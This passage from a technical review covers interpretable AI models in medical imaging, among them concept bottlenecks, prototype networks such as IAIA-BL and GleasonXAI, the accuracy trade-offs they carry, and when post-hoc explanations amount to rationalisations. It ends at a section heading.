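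The ACR committee calls its recommendations guidance and expects doctors to also consider the patient's risk factors, other illnesses, life expectancy and anxiety. A model that applies only the chart has none of this information.

### Criteria that build on other criteria

In some published criteria, one finding is calculated from others. For example, doctors use the RANO criteria to judge from MRI scans whether a brain tumour has responded to treatment. Under RANO 2.0, a tumour has progressed if its volume has grown by at least 40% since the baseline scan, or if the product of its two largest perpendicular diameters has grown by at least 25%. A new tumour also counts as progression.

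*TRACE* (Tarek, Saber and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. Its network predicts only the tumour's volume and diameter product on each of two scans, and fixed formulas calculate the other findings from these measurements. This avoids contradictions such as volumes of 10 and 13 cm³ reported alongside growth of 60%, which could occur if a network predicted every finding separately. For those volumes, the formulas give growth of 30%, which is below the threshold for progression. If a radiologist corrects the second volume to 14.5 cm³, the growth becomes 45% and the progression indicator switches on without further input.

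In its last step, TRACE uses a small trained network instead of the RANO rules to choose the final category from the measurements, the calculated changes, the time between the scans and an indicator for new tumours. The network receives each measurement as a list of numbers instead of a single value, and Tarek and colleagues acknowledge that these lists may carry extra information.

They also addressed the problem that a sequentially trained *h* has with corrections. During training, they randomly replaced some predicted measurements with the true ones and penalised the network if its answer changed. The chance of replacement rose from 30% to 80% over the first 15 passes through the data. In their tests, this step contributed more to the model's performance than any other component.

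The performance was still modest. The data consisted of 361 pairs of scans from a collection covering 91 patients, and 63.7% of the pairs showed progression. Tarek and colleagues used the F1 score, which falls with both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect model. It was 0.48 averaged over the four response categories, and 0.71 for the simpler question of whether the tumour had progressed. The model also had some help with the measurements, because the software-drawn tumour outlines it received as input were also the source of the "true" volumes.

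### Where the findings come from

Labeling is the main expense in building a concept bottleneck, because experts have to label each finding in thousands of images. Hou and colleagues describe methods that try to avoid this work. In one called LaBo, the language model GPT-3 writes short descriptions of what each diagnosis looks like. A second model scores how well an image matches each description, and a weighted sum of the scores determines the diagnosis. Other researchers have adapted the method to dermoscopy.

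The descriptions are fixed before the model sees a patient, so the explanation is still built in. But no professional body has agreed on them, and no expert has checked the scores image by image, so a score labelled "irregular border" may measure something else. GleasonXAI, a network that grades prostate tissue, uses pathologists' descriptions instead.

### Comparison with stored patches

A radiologist can disagree with a concept bottleneck's prediction of "spiculated" but can't see what led to it. Prototype models address this by comparing parts of the new image with patches from training images. *IAIA-BL* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) adapts ProtoPNet, a prototype network that works well for identifying birds, to mammograms. The adapted model first predicts the margin of a mass and then uses the margin to predict malignancy.

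The input is a crop of the mammogram that contains the mass and some tissue around it. The network turns the crop into a grid of 14 by 14 squares and describes each square with 512 numbers. A prototype is also a list of 512 numbers, copied from one square of a training image. For every square *l* and prototype *j*, the model computes the squared distance between the two lists, $d_{j,l}$, and converts it into a similarity score:

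$$s_{j,l}=\log\frac{d_{j,l}+1}{d_{j,l}+\epsilon}$$

The constant ε keeps the score finite when the two lists are identical. If ε is 0.0001, a distance of 0 gives a score of 9.2, a distance of 0.1 gives 2.4, and a distance of 1 gives 0.7. The score therefore depends almost entirely on close matches.

Each prototype now has 196 similarity scores, one per square. ProtoPNet keeps only the highest. IAIA-BL averages the top 5%, which is nine squares, because a margin runs all the way around a mass. The final model has 11 prototypes: four for circumscribed margins, three for indistinct and four for spiculated. A weighted sum of their average scores gives one score for each type of margin, and a second formula turns these into a malignancy score:

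$$y_{\text{mal}}=-16\,y_{\text{circumscribed}}-10\,y_{\text{indistinct}}+6\,y_{\text{spiculated}}$$

The probability of cancer is $\sigma\big((y_{\text{mal}}-155)/100\big)$, where $y_{\text{mal}}$ is the malignancy score and σ is the logistic function. Suppose a mass scores −10 for circumscribed, −5 for indistinct and 10 for spiculated. Its malignancy score is 160 + 50 + 60 = 270, and the probability is 76%. Swapping the scores for circumscribed and spiculated lowers the malignancy score to −170 and the probability to about 4%.

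Anyone can inspect these weights, and a radiologist might well question the −10 for an indistinct margin, which usually counts as suspicious. Barnett and colleagues fitted the formula to a limited set of masses, so the weights may not hold for other patients.

Barnett and colleagues first trained the part of the model that predicts margins. They then fitted the malignancy formula to that part's scores without changing the part any further, so that the cancer labels could not influence what the model treats as a spiculated margin.

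The radiologist sees which part of the mass matched a prototype, the training image the prototype came from, and how much the match added to the margin's score. This can expose a mistake. In one example, the model classified a spiculated mass as circumscribed. The display highlighted only a smooth stretch at the top of the mass, so a radiologist who saw it would know that the model had missed the spicules at the bottom.

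### Healthy tissue as evidence of spiculation

Barnett and colleagues first applied an unmodified ProtoPNet to mammograms. The model was highly accurate on validation images kept out of training and seemed to have learned medically relevant features. But some of its prototypes for spiculated margins showed healthy tissue, so the model was classifying masses as spiculated because the tissue near them resembled healthy tissue in a training image. ProtoPNet's training had not required a prototype to contain any part of a mass.

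This shortcut was not visible in the accuracy figures. The researchers found it because a prototype corresponds to a place in an actual image, which they could look at.

Cropping out the surrounding tissue to fix this made the model much worse in a preliminary experiment on public data. The measure was the AUROC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). For telling spiculated margins from others, the AUROC was 0.80 when the crop included a 100-pixel border around the mass and 0.64 when it didn't, perhaps because the tight crops cut into the margin.

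They kept the surrounding tissue and changed the training instead. A radiologist marked the relevant parts of the margin on 30 images. From these markings the researchers made a mask $m_i$ for each image, with 0 for relevant pixels and 1 for all others, and added a penalty to the loss:

$$\text{Fine}=\sum_i\Big(\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{same margin}}\lVert m_i\odot A_{ij}\rVert+\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{other margins}}\lVert A_{ij}\rVert\Big)$$

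Here $A_{ij}$ is the map of where image *i* resembles prototype *j*. Multiplying it by the mask (⊙) leaves only the resemblance outside the marked area. On an image of a spiculated mass, the penalty therefore grows if a spiculated prototype matches anything outside the marked margin, or if a prototype for another margin type matches any part of the image. Most images were marked only with a rectangle around the mass, and for those the penalty applied to matches outside the rectangle.

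Two other terms in the loss pull the squares of an image toward prototypes of the correct margin and push them away from prototypes of other margins. In *Interpretable Mammographic Image Classification using Case-Based Reasoning and Deep Learning* (Barnett et al., 2021), these terms have weights of 0.8 and 0.08, while the penalty has a weight of only 0.001. Doubling the penalty's weight made the predictions worse, and removing the penalty made the model rely more on irrelevant areas.

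### IAIA-BL compared with an ordinary network

The data were 1,136 images from 484 patients at Duke University's hospitals. Other tissue obscured the margin in 579 of the images, and the 41 with microlobulated (finely scalloped) margins were too few to learn from. Excluding these left 516 images, of which 78 formed the test set for margins and 75 the test set for malignancy. Barnett and colleagues compared IAIA-BL with the original ProtoPNet and with VGG-16, an ordinary image classifier.

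| Measure | IAIA-BL | ProtoPNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for type of margin | 0.951 | 0.911 | 0.947 |
| AUROC for malignancy | 0.84 | – | 0.87 |
| Strongest activation inside the mass | 94% | 51% | 45% |
| Strongest activation on the marked margin | 41% | 24% | 21% |

The last two rows give the percentage of each model's highest-valued pixels (the top 5% by value on its map) that fall in the right place. VGG-16 has no map of its own, so its figures come from Grad-CAM.

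IAIA-BL matched the ordinary network, VGG-16, on margins and was slightly behind on malignancy. VGG-16 had an advantage, because the researchers chose the version that did best on the test images. With 75 images, the uncertainty on malignancy is large, and the 95% confidence interval for IAIA-BL's AUROC runs from 0.74 to 0.94. Radiologists who estimated the probability of cancer for the same images reached an AUROC of 0.91, although they worked on consumer-grade monitors and don't normally give such estimates.

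IAIA-BL reached a kappa of 0.74 for agreement with the radiologist who had labelled the margins, compared with 0.48 to 0.65 between radiologists in three earlier studies. The comparison favours IAIA-BL because it had learned from that same radiologist's labels. VGG-16 also reached 0.74.

The location figures show that the model now makes its comparisons almost entirely within the mass, as the penalty was designed to ensure. But 59% of the strongest activation still lies outside the part of the margin that the radiologist considered relevant. The penalty also controls only where the model finds a match, so a square at the edge of a mass could match on brightness or texture rather than spicules.

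The malignancy estimate alone would change little for a patient, because doctors recommend a biopsy for any mass with more than a 2% chance of cancer. They would recommend one for both masses in the example above, whose probabilities were 76% and 4%. Barnett and colleagues argue that a model can influence this decision only if its output includes reasons that a radiologist can check.

### Later prototype models

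IAIA-BL's prototypes often covered much of the mass, so the radiologist had to work out which detail of the margin mattered. Yang, Kishore and colleagues (2024), several of whom had worked on IAIA-BL, designed *FPN-IAIA-BL* to use smaller prototypes. The network produces grids at several scales, from 14 by 14 to 56 by 56 squares, and each prototype belongs to one scale. A square in the finest grid covers a sixteenth of the area of a square in the coarsest.

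The researchers also changed how the model measures similarity. It uses cosine similarity, which is high when two lists of numbers have similar proportions. It subtracts the average similarity over the whole image from the average of the best matches. A prototype that matches a few squares at 0.9 in an image that averages 0.2 scores 0.7. One that matches everything at about 0.9 scores close to 0, so a pattern found throughout the breast no longer counts as evidence. The researchers also added images without a mass as a separate class.

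The highlighted areas became smaller and followed the margin more closely, but the average AUROC for margin type fell from 0.95 to 0.88. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to a larger network that is harder to train. The radiologists on the team found the prototypes for circumscribed and spiculated margins convincing. Despite a version of the penalty, those for indistinct margins again often matched tissue outside the mass, possibly because healthy breast tissue has soft boundaries too.

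Hou and colleagues review several models that adapt prototypes to other kinds of images. One difficulty is that an abnormality on a chest X-ray may be a small spot or fill a lung, whereas a bird's beak takes up a fairly constant share of a photograph. XProtoNet therefore predicts the area in which a sign of disease occurs and adds up the similarity across that area. MProtoNet extends the method to three-dimensional MRI scans of brain tumours, and INSightR-Net uses it to grade diabetic retinopathy on a continuous scale. One group found that accuracy dropped when it used prototypes to detect Alzheimer's disease on MRI, while another reported that radiologists were highly satisfied with the explanations for breast masses.

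In some newer models, each prototype is a list of numbers that the network has learned freely, rather than a patch copied from a training image. The software illustrates each prototype with several images that come close to it. Hou and colleagues find that these models are generally more accurate, but few researchers have tried them on medical images. A user shown a copied patch can't tell whether the model matched the colour, the texture or something else. Seeing several examples helps, because if they all share a texture but differ in colour, the model more likely matched the texture.

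Most of these medical models attach their prototypes directly to a disease or grade. For example, they show the radiologist a training image of pneumonia that resembles the new image, but don't name a finding the two share. These explanations are built in, but they don't follow structured criteria. IAIA-BL follows such criteria for one BI-RADS feature, the margin of a mass. Barnett and colleagues suggest that the mass's shape could be added with little change to the method.

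## What is gained and lost by holding a model to experts' criteria?

Unlike IAIA-BL, GleasonXAI covers all three patterns in current use in the Gleason grading system (3, 4 and 5). Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues trained it on 1,015 tissue cores, which are small round samples mounted in rows on a slide (*Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer*, 2025). Of the 54 pathologists from ten countries who took part, one helped draft the vocabulary, six marked Gleason patterns and 47 labelled the findings behind them.

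### The vocabulary and the labels

The vocabulary has nine findings, each belonging to one Gleason pattern. The last column of the table gives kappa for agreement among the three pathologists who labelled each image.

| Finding | Appearance | Pattern | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual glands | Separate, well-formed glands | 3 | 0.71 |
| Compressed glands | Squeezed or angular glands | 3 | 0.15 |
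| Poorly formed glands | Fused or incomplete glands | 4 | 0.53 |
| Cribriform glands | Sheets of cells with several holes, like a sieve | 4 | 0.43 |
| Glomeruloid glands | A tuft of cells inside a gland | 4 | 0.33 |
| Groups of tumour cells | Solid clusters | 5 | 0.55 |
| Cords | Cells in strands | 5 | 0.53 |
| Comedonecrosis | Dead cells in the centre of a gland or cluster | 5 | 0.35 |
| Single cells | Isolated tumour cells | 5 | 0.18 |

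The pathologists who labelled the findings saw the outline of an area that had already been assigned a Gleason pattern, and were asked to mark the findings that explained it. They could also choose findings from another pattern or write their own. Even so, the labels record how pathologists justify a grade they have been shown, which may differ from how they arrive at one.

### From findings to a Gleason pattern

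GleasonXAI is a segmentation network, which labels every pixel instead of the image as a whole. For each pixel it estimates the probability of each finding and of benign tissue. The probability of a Gleason pattern is the sum for its findings:

$$P(\text{pattern 4})=P(\text{cribriform})+P(\text{glomeruloid})+P(\text{poorly formed})$$

A pixel might have probabilities of 0.40 for individual glands, 0.30 for cribriform glands, 0.25 for poorly formed glands and 0.05 for benign tissue. The cribriform and poorly formed glands give pattern 4 a total of 0.55, against 0.40 for pattern 3, so the pixel counts as pattern 4. But its most likely single finding is individual glands, which belongs to pattern 3. The example images in the paper colour each pixel by its most likely finding, so a pathologist would see a pattern 3 finding as the explanation for a pattern 4 pixel.

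The training uses soft labels, which keep the pathologists' disagreements. If two of them mark a pixel as cribriform and the third as poorly formed, the network learns to predict two-thirds cribriform and one-third poorly formed. A majority vote would discard the third opinion and give no label to the 13.6% of tissue pixels where no finding had a majority.

### GleasonXAI's accuracy

Mittmann and colleagues measured accuracy with the Dice score, which compares two marked areas:

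$$\text{Dice}=\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

Here *A* is the set of pixels the model assigns to a pattern, and *B* is the set the pathologists assign to it. If the model marks 80 pixels, the pathologists mark 100, and 60 are in both, the score is 120/180, or 0.67. The score ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical areas.

GleasonXAI scored 0.713 on Gleason patterns, compared with 0.691 for the same network trained directly on the patterns. The German Cancer Research Center (DKFZ) press release *Transparent artificial intelligence improves assessment of prostate cancer aggressiveness* concludes that explainable AI is possible "without compromising performance".

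That comparison used the same loss for both models, the one that suited GleasonXAI. The researchers also tried other losses, and a supplementary table in their preprint of the same title (Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues, 2024) includes a more accurate direct model.

| Trained on | Loss | Dice | Match with the spread of opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings (GleasonXAI) | Soft Dice | 0.713 | 0.677 |
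| Gleason patterns | Soft Dice | 0.691 | 0.651 |
| Gleason patterns | Cross-entropy, soft labels | 0.736 | 0.663 |

The last column is a version of the Dice score that compares the model's probabilities with the pathologists' split opinions, while the ordinary Dice score compares only the model's top choice with the majority vote. GleasonXAI is slightly ahead on one measure and slightly behind on the other. The test set had only about 150 cores, so using the findings probably reduced accuracy little or not at all here, and the results don't support the claim that it improved accuracy.

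Soft labels made a large difference. Among models trained on findings with cross-entropy loss, those trained with soft labels reached an average Dice score of 0.625 across the Gleason pattern classes, while those trained with majority votes reached only 0.168.

GleasonXAI is much less accurate on findings than on the patterns computed from them, with class-averaged Dice scores of 0.367 and 0.711 respectively. Many errors confuse two findings of the same pattern, such as cribriform and poorly formed glands, which both belong to pattern 4. These errors cancel out when the findings are summed into patterns, so the grade can be right when the stated reason is wrong. Pathologists need to report comedonecrosis because it affects the patient's risk, but the model never ranked it first at any pixel where it was the majority label.

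GleasonXAI is also not yet ready for routine use. Pathologists grade whole biopsies, which are far larger than a core, and in a first test on whole slides the model marked too much tissue as pattern 5.

### What pathologists' disagreement means for an explanation

The pathologists agreed more on grades than on the reasons for them. Kappa was 0.78 for pattern 3, 0.68 for pattern 4 and 0.79 for pattern 5, higher than for almost any finding. They had already seen the assigned pattern, which probably raised their agreement. Pathologists grading prostate cancer usually reach a kappa of only 0.43 to 0.67, according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for prostate cancer AI.

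Agreement also varied between groups of annotators. Averaged over the groups, kappa was 0.61 for individual glands and 0.50 for poorly formed glands, somewhat below the pooled values in the table. Agreement was lowest for compressed glands and single cells, where it was barely better than chance. The published article gives kappas of 0.18 for compressed glands and 0.145 for single cells, but the preprint's table swaps the two values.

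The pathologists agreed even less on finer descriptions. The vocabulary divides the nine findings into 32 sub-descriptions, such as slit-like openings or jagged edges. The pathologists never used three of these, and kappa was below 0.2 for 20 of the other 29. Mittmann and colleagues therefore trained GleasonXAI on the nine broader findings.

A second pathologist will probably agree when GleasonXAI labels an area "individual glands", but may well disagree when it labels one "compressed glands". The second label could be faithful to the model's computation and still be impossible to check, because experts have no shared standard for it. A pathologist who corrects it may only be replacing one defensible opinion with another.

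Soft labels show uncertainty but not its cause. A probability of 0.6 for cribriform glands might mean that the model predicts six in ten pathologists would choose that label, or that the tissue looks unlike anything in its training data. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* recommends comparing a model's findings with the variation between observers as well as with expert labels. For a finding with a kappa of 0.15, the output of even a model as good as the pathologists would often differ from the label.

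These disagreements matter for patients. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* notes that the distinction between patterns 3 and 4 helps determine whether a man gets treatment or active surveillance (regular checks instead of treatment). Disagreements about findings within pattern 4 also matter, because cribriform glands are associated with worse outcomes.

### Comparisons on the same data

The accuracy a model loses when it is restricted to a list of findings depends partly on what counts as the right answer. Findings define a Gleason pattern, much as they define the grade of an arthritic knee, so they give a model nearly all the information it needs. Whether a thyroid nodule is cancer, however, depends on its cells, and an ultrasound image may contain evidence of cancer that no TI-RADS feature covers.

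Three comparisons from 2026 test models on such questions. In *Learning to Measure and Diagnose*, Zhang, Luo and Cao (2026) built a thyroid ultrasound model that estimates measurements of a nodule's shape, brightness and texture, groups them under the five TI-RADS features, and computes the chance of cancer as a weighted sum.

The other two studies used foundation models, large networks trained on broad collections of images that researchers can reuse for many tasks. *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) covers seven tasks on tissue slides from six organs, mostly telling cancer subtypes apart. The ordinary classifier used the pathology foundation model Virchow2, and the interpretable models described the tissue with 989 terms taken from the captions of teaching videos.

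*Distilling CT Foundation Models into Editable Concept Bottlenecks* (Tushar, Adamo and Rubin, 2026) uses two CT foundation models to predict eight radiologist-rated features of lung nodules, including spiculation and texture. It then combines the predicted features with the nodule's size to estimate the risk of cancer. The table gives the AUROC for each study. The lung nodule results are from a hospital whose scans were not used in training.

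| Task | Direct from the image | Interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| Thyroid nodules, ThyroidXL data | 0.950 | 0.948 |
| Thyroid nodules, TN3K data | 0.813 | 0.795 |
| Tissue slides, terms for the whole slide | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Tissue slides, terms for each tile | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Lung nodules, CT-FM model | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Lung nodules, FMCIB model | 0.67 | 0.73 |

The thyroid model lost almost no performance. Three earlier concept-based methods that Zhang and colleagues ran on the same images scored between 0.60 and 0.85, so the loss depends heavily on the design. But the thyroid model works with measurements instead of findings. In the example of a benign nodule, one influential measurement is "GLCM Id", which describes how uniform the texture is. A radiologist can look at a nodule and disagree that it is "hypoechoic", but can hardly correct a GLCM Id by eye. Zhang and colleagues also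 say that the contribution of each TI-RADS category organises the evidence and doesn't predict the clinical finding.

On tissue slides, the share of wrongly ranked pairs of cases rises from 4% to 7% for the whole-slide model and to 10% for the tile-by-tile one. Lazard and colleagues consider this drop in performance small enough to challenge the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but it seems considerable for a diagnostic tool. Part of the gap comes from using a different foundation model. With the same one, restricting the classifier to the terms lowered performance by about 2 points (0.02).

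To test whether the terms were the right ones, a language model was also used to compare each explanation with a pathologist-curated description of the cancer and score the match from 0 to 1. The tile-by-tile model ranked the cases well, but its explanations averaged only 0.47, compared with 0.09 for random terms.

The interpretable models outperformed the direct models on lung nodules, but the direct models did not receive the nodule's size as a separate input. Size alone reached an AUROC of 0.73, as good as either interpretable model. The models also predicted the features poorly. Even the better foundation model explained only 17% of the variation in radiologists' ratings of spiculation, and almost none for calcification. Tushar and colleagues conclude that the features mainly added transparency.

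Few researchers state in advance how much accuracy they expect to lose. *Certified, Not Explained* (2026) did, predicting that a concept bottleneck would lower AUROC by at most one or two points. The measured drop was 2.7 points, although it was statistically significant in only two of three training runs. The choice of network had a larger effect, since even without a bottleneck, the type used in the study scored 3.9 points lower than an ordinary convolutional network.

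In these studies, the better-designed interpretable models typically lose zero to three points of accuracy, but much larger losses occur. This doesn't support a general rule that interpretable models are less accurate, or that they needn't be. The smallest losses tend to come from models whose criteria define the answer or whose "findings" no longer quite match those clinicians use.

### Going beyond the fixed list

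Designers can recover accuracy by letting a model choose its own concepts. *DDxBasis* (Huang, McKay and Durr, 2026) describes a bottleneck of 144 concepts that the network learns without expert labels. On all five medical datasets, it was the most accurate of the compared methods that reuse a general image network unchanged. Every diagnosis still depends on the concepts, but experts did not set them. The software groups them and looks for matching clinical terms only after training.

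Another option is to keep the experts' findings and add unnamed features. In *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026) converted the output of a pathology foundation model into 2,048 features, of which only a few dozen are active at any spot. They used the GleasonXAI labels to name 69 of the 2,048 features after six findings. They left out compressed glands, glomeruloid glands and single cells because two or more pathologists had agreed on them in too few places.

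The grading network uses all 2,048 features. On biopsies from a separate group of patients, it agreed with three pathologists about as closely as they agreed with each other, at least on images from one of the scanners. To test how much the named features mattered, Zafeiriou and colleagues set those for one Gleason pattern to zero and ran the network again. This removed between 49% and 98% of its predictions of that pattern, so the named features clearly matter, but in the worst case about half the predictions remained without them.

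Experts' findings can also improve a model that has full access to the image. *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined ultrasound images with BI-RADS descriptors assigned by radiologists. The model's AUROC across 14 test datasets was 0.824, and it fell to 0.781 when the model was retrained without the margin descriptors. Some of that difference presumably reflects the radiologists' skill in reading the images.

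*Interpretable Tissue Architecture Complements Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) reports a similar gain from adding software-made measurements of cells and their arrangement to a foundation model. The AUROC for distinguishing two types of lung cancer rose from 0.714 to 0.797. However, the researchers used the same data splits to select the measurements and report the results, which tends to exaggerate the benefit.

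### Signals that no criterion covers

A stronger objection to fixed criteria is that images contain useful information nobody has put into words. The best evidence comes from mammograms on which radiologists found no cancer. Mirai, a model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Massachusetts General Hospital, estimates a woman's risk of developing breast cancer from the four standard mammogram views, without using her age or family history.

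BI-RADS does rate the breast as a whole by its density, the proportion of glandular and fibrous tissue. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) describes a comparison of Mirai with density on 123,091 mammograms from 67,019 women. AJMC's *Rethinking Supplemental Screening* (2026) reports that the AUROC for cancer within five years was 0.71 for Mirai and 0.53, barely better than chance, for density. Adding density to Mirai's score did not improve the prediction.

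Another study, of about 183,000 women with negative mammograms, gave similar results over two and ten years. Gadgil, one of its researchers, said in Silverberg's report for the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that many people had assumed the risk AI detects was simply breast density. The results suggest that Mirai responds to something else, though nobody has yet described it as a finding that radiologists could look for.

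This comparison doesn't show that BI-RADS misses much when a mass is visible. The BI-RADS terms for shape and margin describe lesions, and radiologists never meant them to predict cancer in a breast that looks normal. Some of the later cancers may already have been present but too faint for a reader to notice. Radiology Business' *AI model helps discern patients' need for supplemental breast imaging* indicates that the lead researchers on the comparison with density were at Massachusetts General Hospital, which helped develop Mirai. Still, a model restricted to BI-RADS terms could not use whatever Mirai detects.

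Supporters of built-in criteria can reply that such a signal doesn't have to be hidden. Engineers can add it as a separate input with its own label. If *c* is the list of findings and *r* is a risk score, the diagnosis becomes

$$y=\sigma\Big(b+\sum_j w_j c_j+v\,r\Big)$$

where *w* and *v* are weights, *b* is a constant and σ is the logistic function. Suppose that the constant and the findings add up to −2, which corresponds to a 12% chance of cancer, and the risk score adds 0.7. The chance rises to 21%. A radiologist can see that the score accounts for the difference and can ignore it if there is reason to distrust it. The lung-nodule model treats size this way, which is how Tushar and colleagues could tell that size was doing most of the work.

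The label shows the signal's influence but doesn't explain the signal itself. A radiologist can check a spiculated margin against the image but has nothing to check a risk score against. A score computed from the whole mammogram may also reflect the mass itself, in which case it can weaken the effect of a radiologist's correction to the margin, as any side channel can.

This problem is smaller when the score measures something other than the diagnosis. Clairity Breast is the first image-only model for breast cancer risk that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised. According to ICT&health's *AI outperforms breast density in predicting five-year cancer risk*, cancer rates were 5.9% in its high-risk group and 1.3% in its low-risk group, compared with 3.2% and 2.7% when the women were grouped by breast density. In The ASCO Post's *Image-Only AI Model Outperforms Breast Density*,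 Christiane Kuhl, who presented the results, recommends such models as a complement to traditional markers.

Guidelines cited in RSNA's *Changes in AI Mammogram Risk Scores Over Time* recommend that women aged 35 or over with a five-year risk above 1.7% consider an MRI scan in addition to a yearly mammogram. Used this way, the score helps decide who needs another scan, and the radiologist can still describe and classify any visible mass by its BI-RADS features. Constance Lehman, who led the study covered in the RSNA article, is also chief executive of Clairity, according to Healthcare in Europe.

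## When is an explanation a rationalisation?

A radiologist can check a reason such as "spiculated margin" against the mammogram. But even if the margin is spiculated, it may not have influenced the model's diagnosis. Two tests help to detect this. The removal test checks whether the diagnosis would have been the same without the cited grounds. The swap test checks whether the explanation would have been the same if the diagnosis had rested on something else.

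Suppose a model labels a mass malignant and the explanation cites its spiculated margin. In the removal test, an engineer smooths the margin in the image, changes nothing else, and runs the model again. If the model still labels the mass malignant, the margin wasn't necessary for the diagnosis. In the swap test, the engineer uses the same explanation method on another model that labels the same mass malignant because of a mark left by the scanner. If that explanation also cites the margin, the method doesn't distinguish between the two models.

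A plausible explanation that fails the removal test is a rationalisation. An explanation that passes the removal test but fails the swap test is correct by luck, because the same method would have produced the same explanation for a model that ignored the margin.

The removal test can mislead when a diagnosis has more support than it needs. For the thyroid nodule with 10 TI-RADS points, removing either "taller than wide" or the punctate echogenic foci leaves the level at TR5, but removing both lowers it to TR4. An engineer therefore has to remove grounds in combination as well as singly, and should check how much the score changes as well as whether the label does.

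### Points, written reasons and heatmaps

A sum of TI-RADS points passes both tests if the chart actually computes the result. For the nodule with 7 points, removing "taller than wide" alone changed the advice. If the total had come from other features, the points would appear next to those features.

This covers only the step from the findings to the level. The network that predicted "taller than wide" may have responded to something other than the nodule's shape, such as measurement marks on the image, so each finding needs its own removal test. A TI-RADS form could also look exactly the same but fail both tests if a model classified the nodule directly and software then filled in the form to match.

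No experiment is needed to show that the written justifications in the dermatology study by Xu and colleagues fail the swap test, because GPT-4V received no information about how the classifier had chosen its label. A particular justification could still pass the removal test if it mentioned a feature that the classifier happened to use. A model that explains its own answer might do better, but only experiments can show whether it does.

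A heatmap is harder to classify because it marks a region without giving a reason. Occlusion can show that the region mattered. But a radiologist who sees red on a spiculated mass will probably conclude that the spicules mattered, even though the map might look the same if the model had responded to the brightness of the mass.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows two maps of the evidence in a photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The two maps look essentially the same. Rudin, who later helped to design IAIA-BL, objects that researchers tend to publish maps only for the correct label, which hides this problem.

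In a 2021 article, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam called the missing step the interpretability gap. Holm (2023) recounts their argument in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*: the clinician has to work out why the red area on the heat map mattered, and is likely to assume it was because of whatever a clinician would have noticed there. The rationalisation is then partly the reader's own work, because the map shows only a location, which may be right, and the reader adds a medical reason that nobody has tested.

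### Summaries that leave things out

Rudin argues more generally that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong". If an explanation matched everything the model computes, it would be equivalent to the model and could replace it. So any explanation simpler than the model must differ from it somewhere.

This argument shows that the explanation is incomplete or fails for some images, but not that the grounds it cites are false. The summary "Most of the score came from the margin" can pass both tests even though it leaves out thousands of small influences. An approximate but honest summary cites something that affected the result, and the summary would have been different if the result had depended on something else.

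Holm compares such summaries with the ideal gas law, which describes gas molecules as points that don't attract each other. That is false, but the law still describes well how pressure depends on temperature. Physicists also know when the law fails, for example at very high pressures. Few post-hoc methods have limits that are as well understood, and Holm accepts that their real challenge is to meet the standard of a validated scientific model.

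Some post-hoc methods fit a simple model to the outputs of a complicated one and present the simple model as the explanation. Rudin points out that if the two agree on 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong for the other 10%, and a user can't tell whether a given case is among them. Even perfect agreement would not make the explanation faithful. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so the simple model could have matched the scores even if COMPAS did not use race itself.

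The same thing could happen in breast imaging. Cancer is more common in older women, so a simple model based on age might reproduce many of an AI's outputs even though the AI never received anyone's age. Rudin suggests calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, which would be accurate here.

### Explaining a diagnosis and justifying it

An explanation, in the sense used so far, shows the radiologist what made the model answer "malignant", while a justification gives grounds for believing that the mass is malignant. A sentence can be an explanation, a justification or both.

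*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) illustrates the difference with a manager who rejects a proposal to improve an organisation's technical infrastructure. The manager truthfully cites a lack of money, but the actual reason is a worry about how the changes would affect the manager's own job. The lack of money is a good reason to reject the proposal, but it fails the removal test because the manager would have refused even with enough money.

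Similarly, suppose a model labels a mass malignant because of a scanner mark, and a language model then writes that the margin is spiculated. The radiologist checks the image and agrees. In the older study mentioned at the start, 81% of lesions with such margins were cancer. The radiologist therefore has a strong case for a biopsy that doesn't depend on the AI, so it makes no difference to the patient that the explanation was a rationalisation.

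A finding supports a diagnosis only if it is present and favours that diagnosis over the alternatives. When GPT-4V called a harmless mole a melanoma, the findings it cited met the first condition at best. If a written justification lists only the signs in favour of a diagnosis, the radiologist or dermatologist has to look for the signs against it.

Even a thorough check reveals little about the model. The radiologist doesn't learn whether the model used the margin, and so can't tell how it will behave with the next patient or how much evidence its verdict adds for this one. Suppose that, among masses with spiculated margins, the model is four times as likely to answer "malignant" when the mass is cancer as when it is not. That answer then raises the probability of cancer from 81% to about 94%. But if the model merely detected the same margin that the radiologist has already seen, the probability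 stays at 81%. A radiologist who doesn't know what the model relied on could easily count the same evidence twice.

Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, that an insincere justification is a poor guide to action. A manager who falsely cites a lack of money would still refuse if the money became available. Similarly, a radiologist who finds that the margin is actually smooth has refuted the written reason, but doesn't know whether to reject the model's diagnosis too. In a concept bottleneck model, the radiologist can correct the finding and see the diagnosis recomputed.

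### The case against post-hoc explanations

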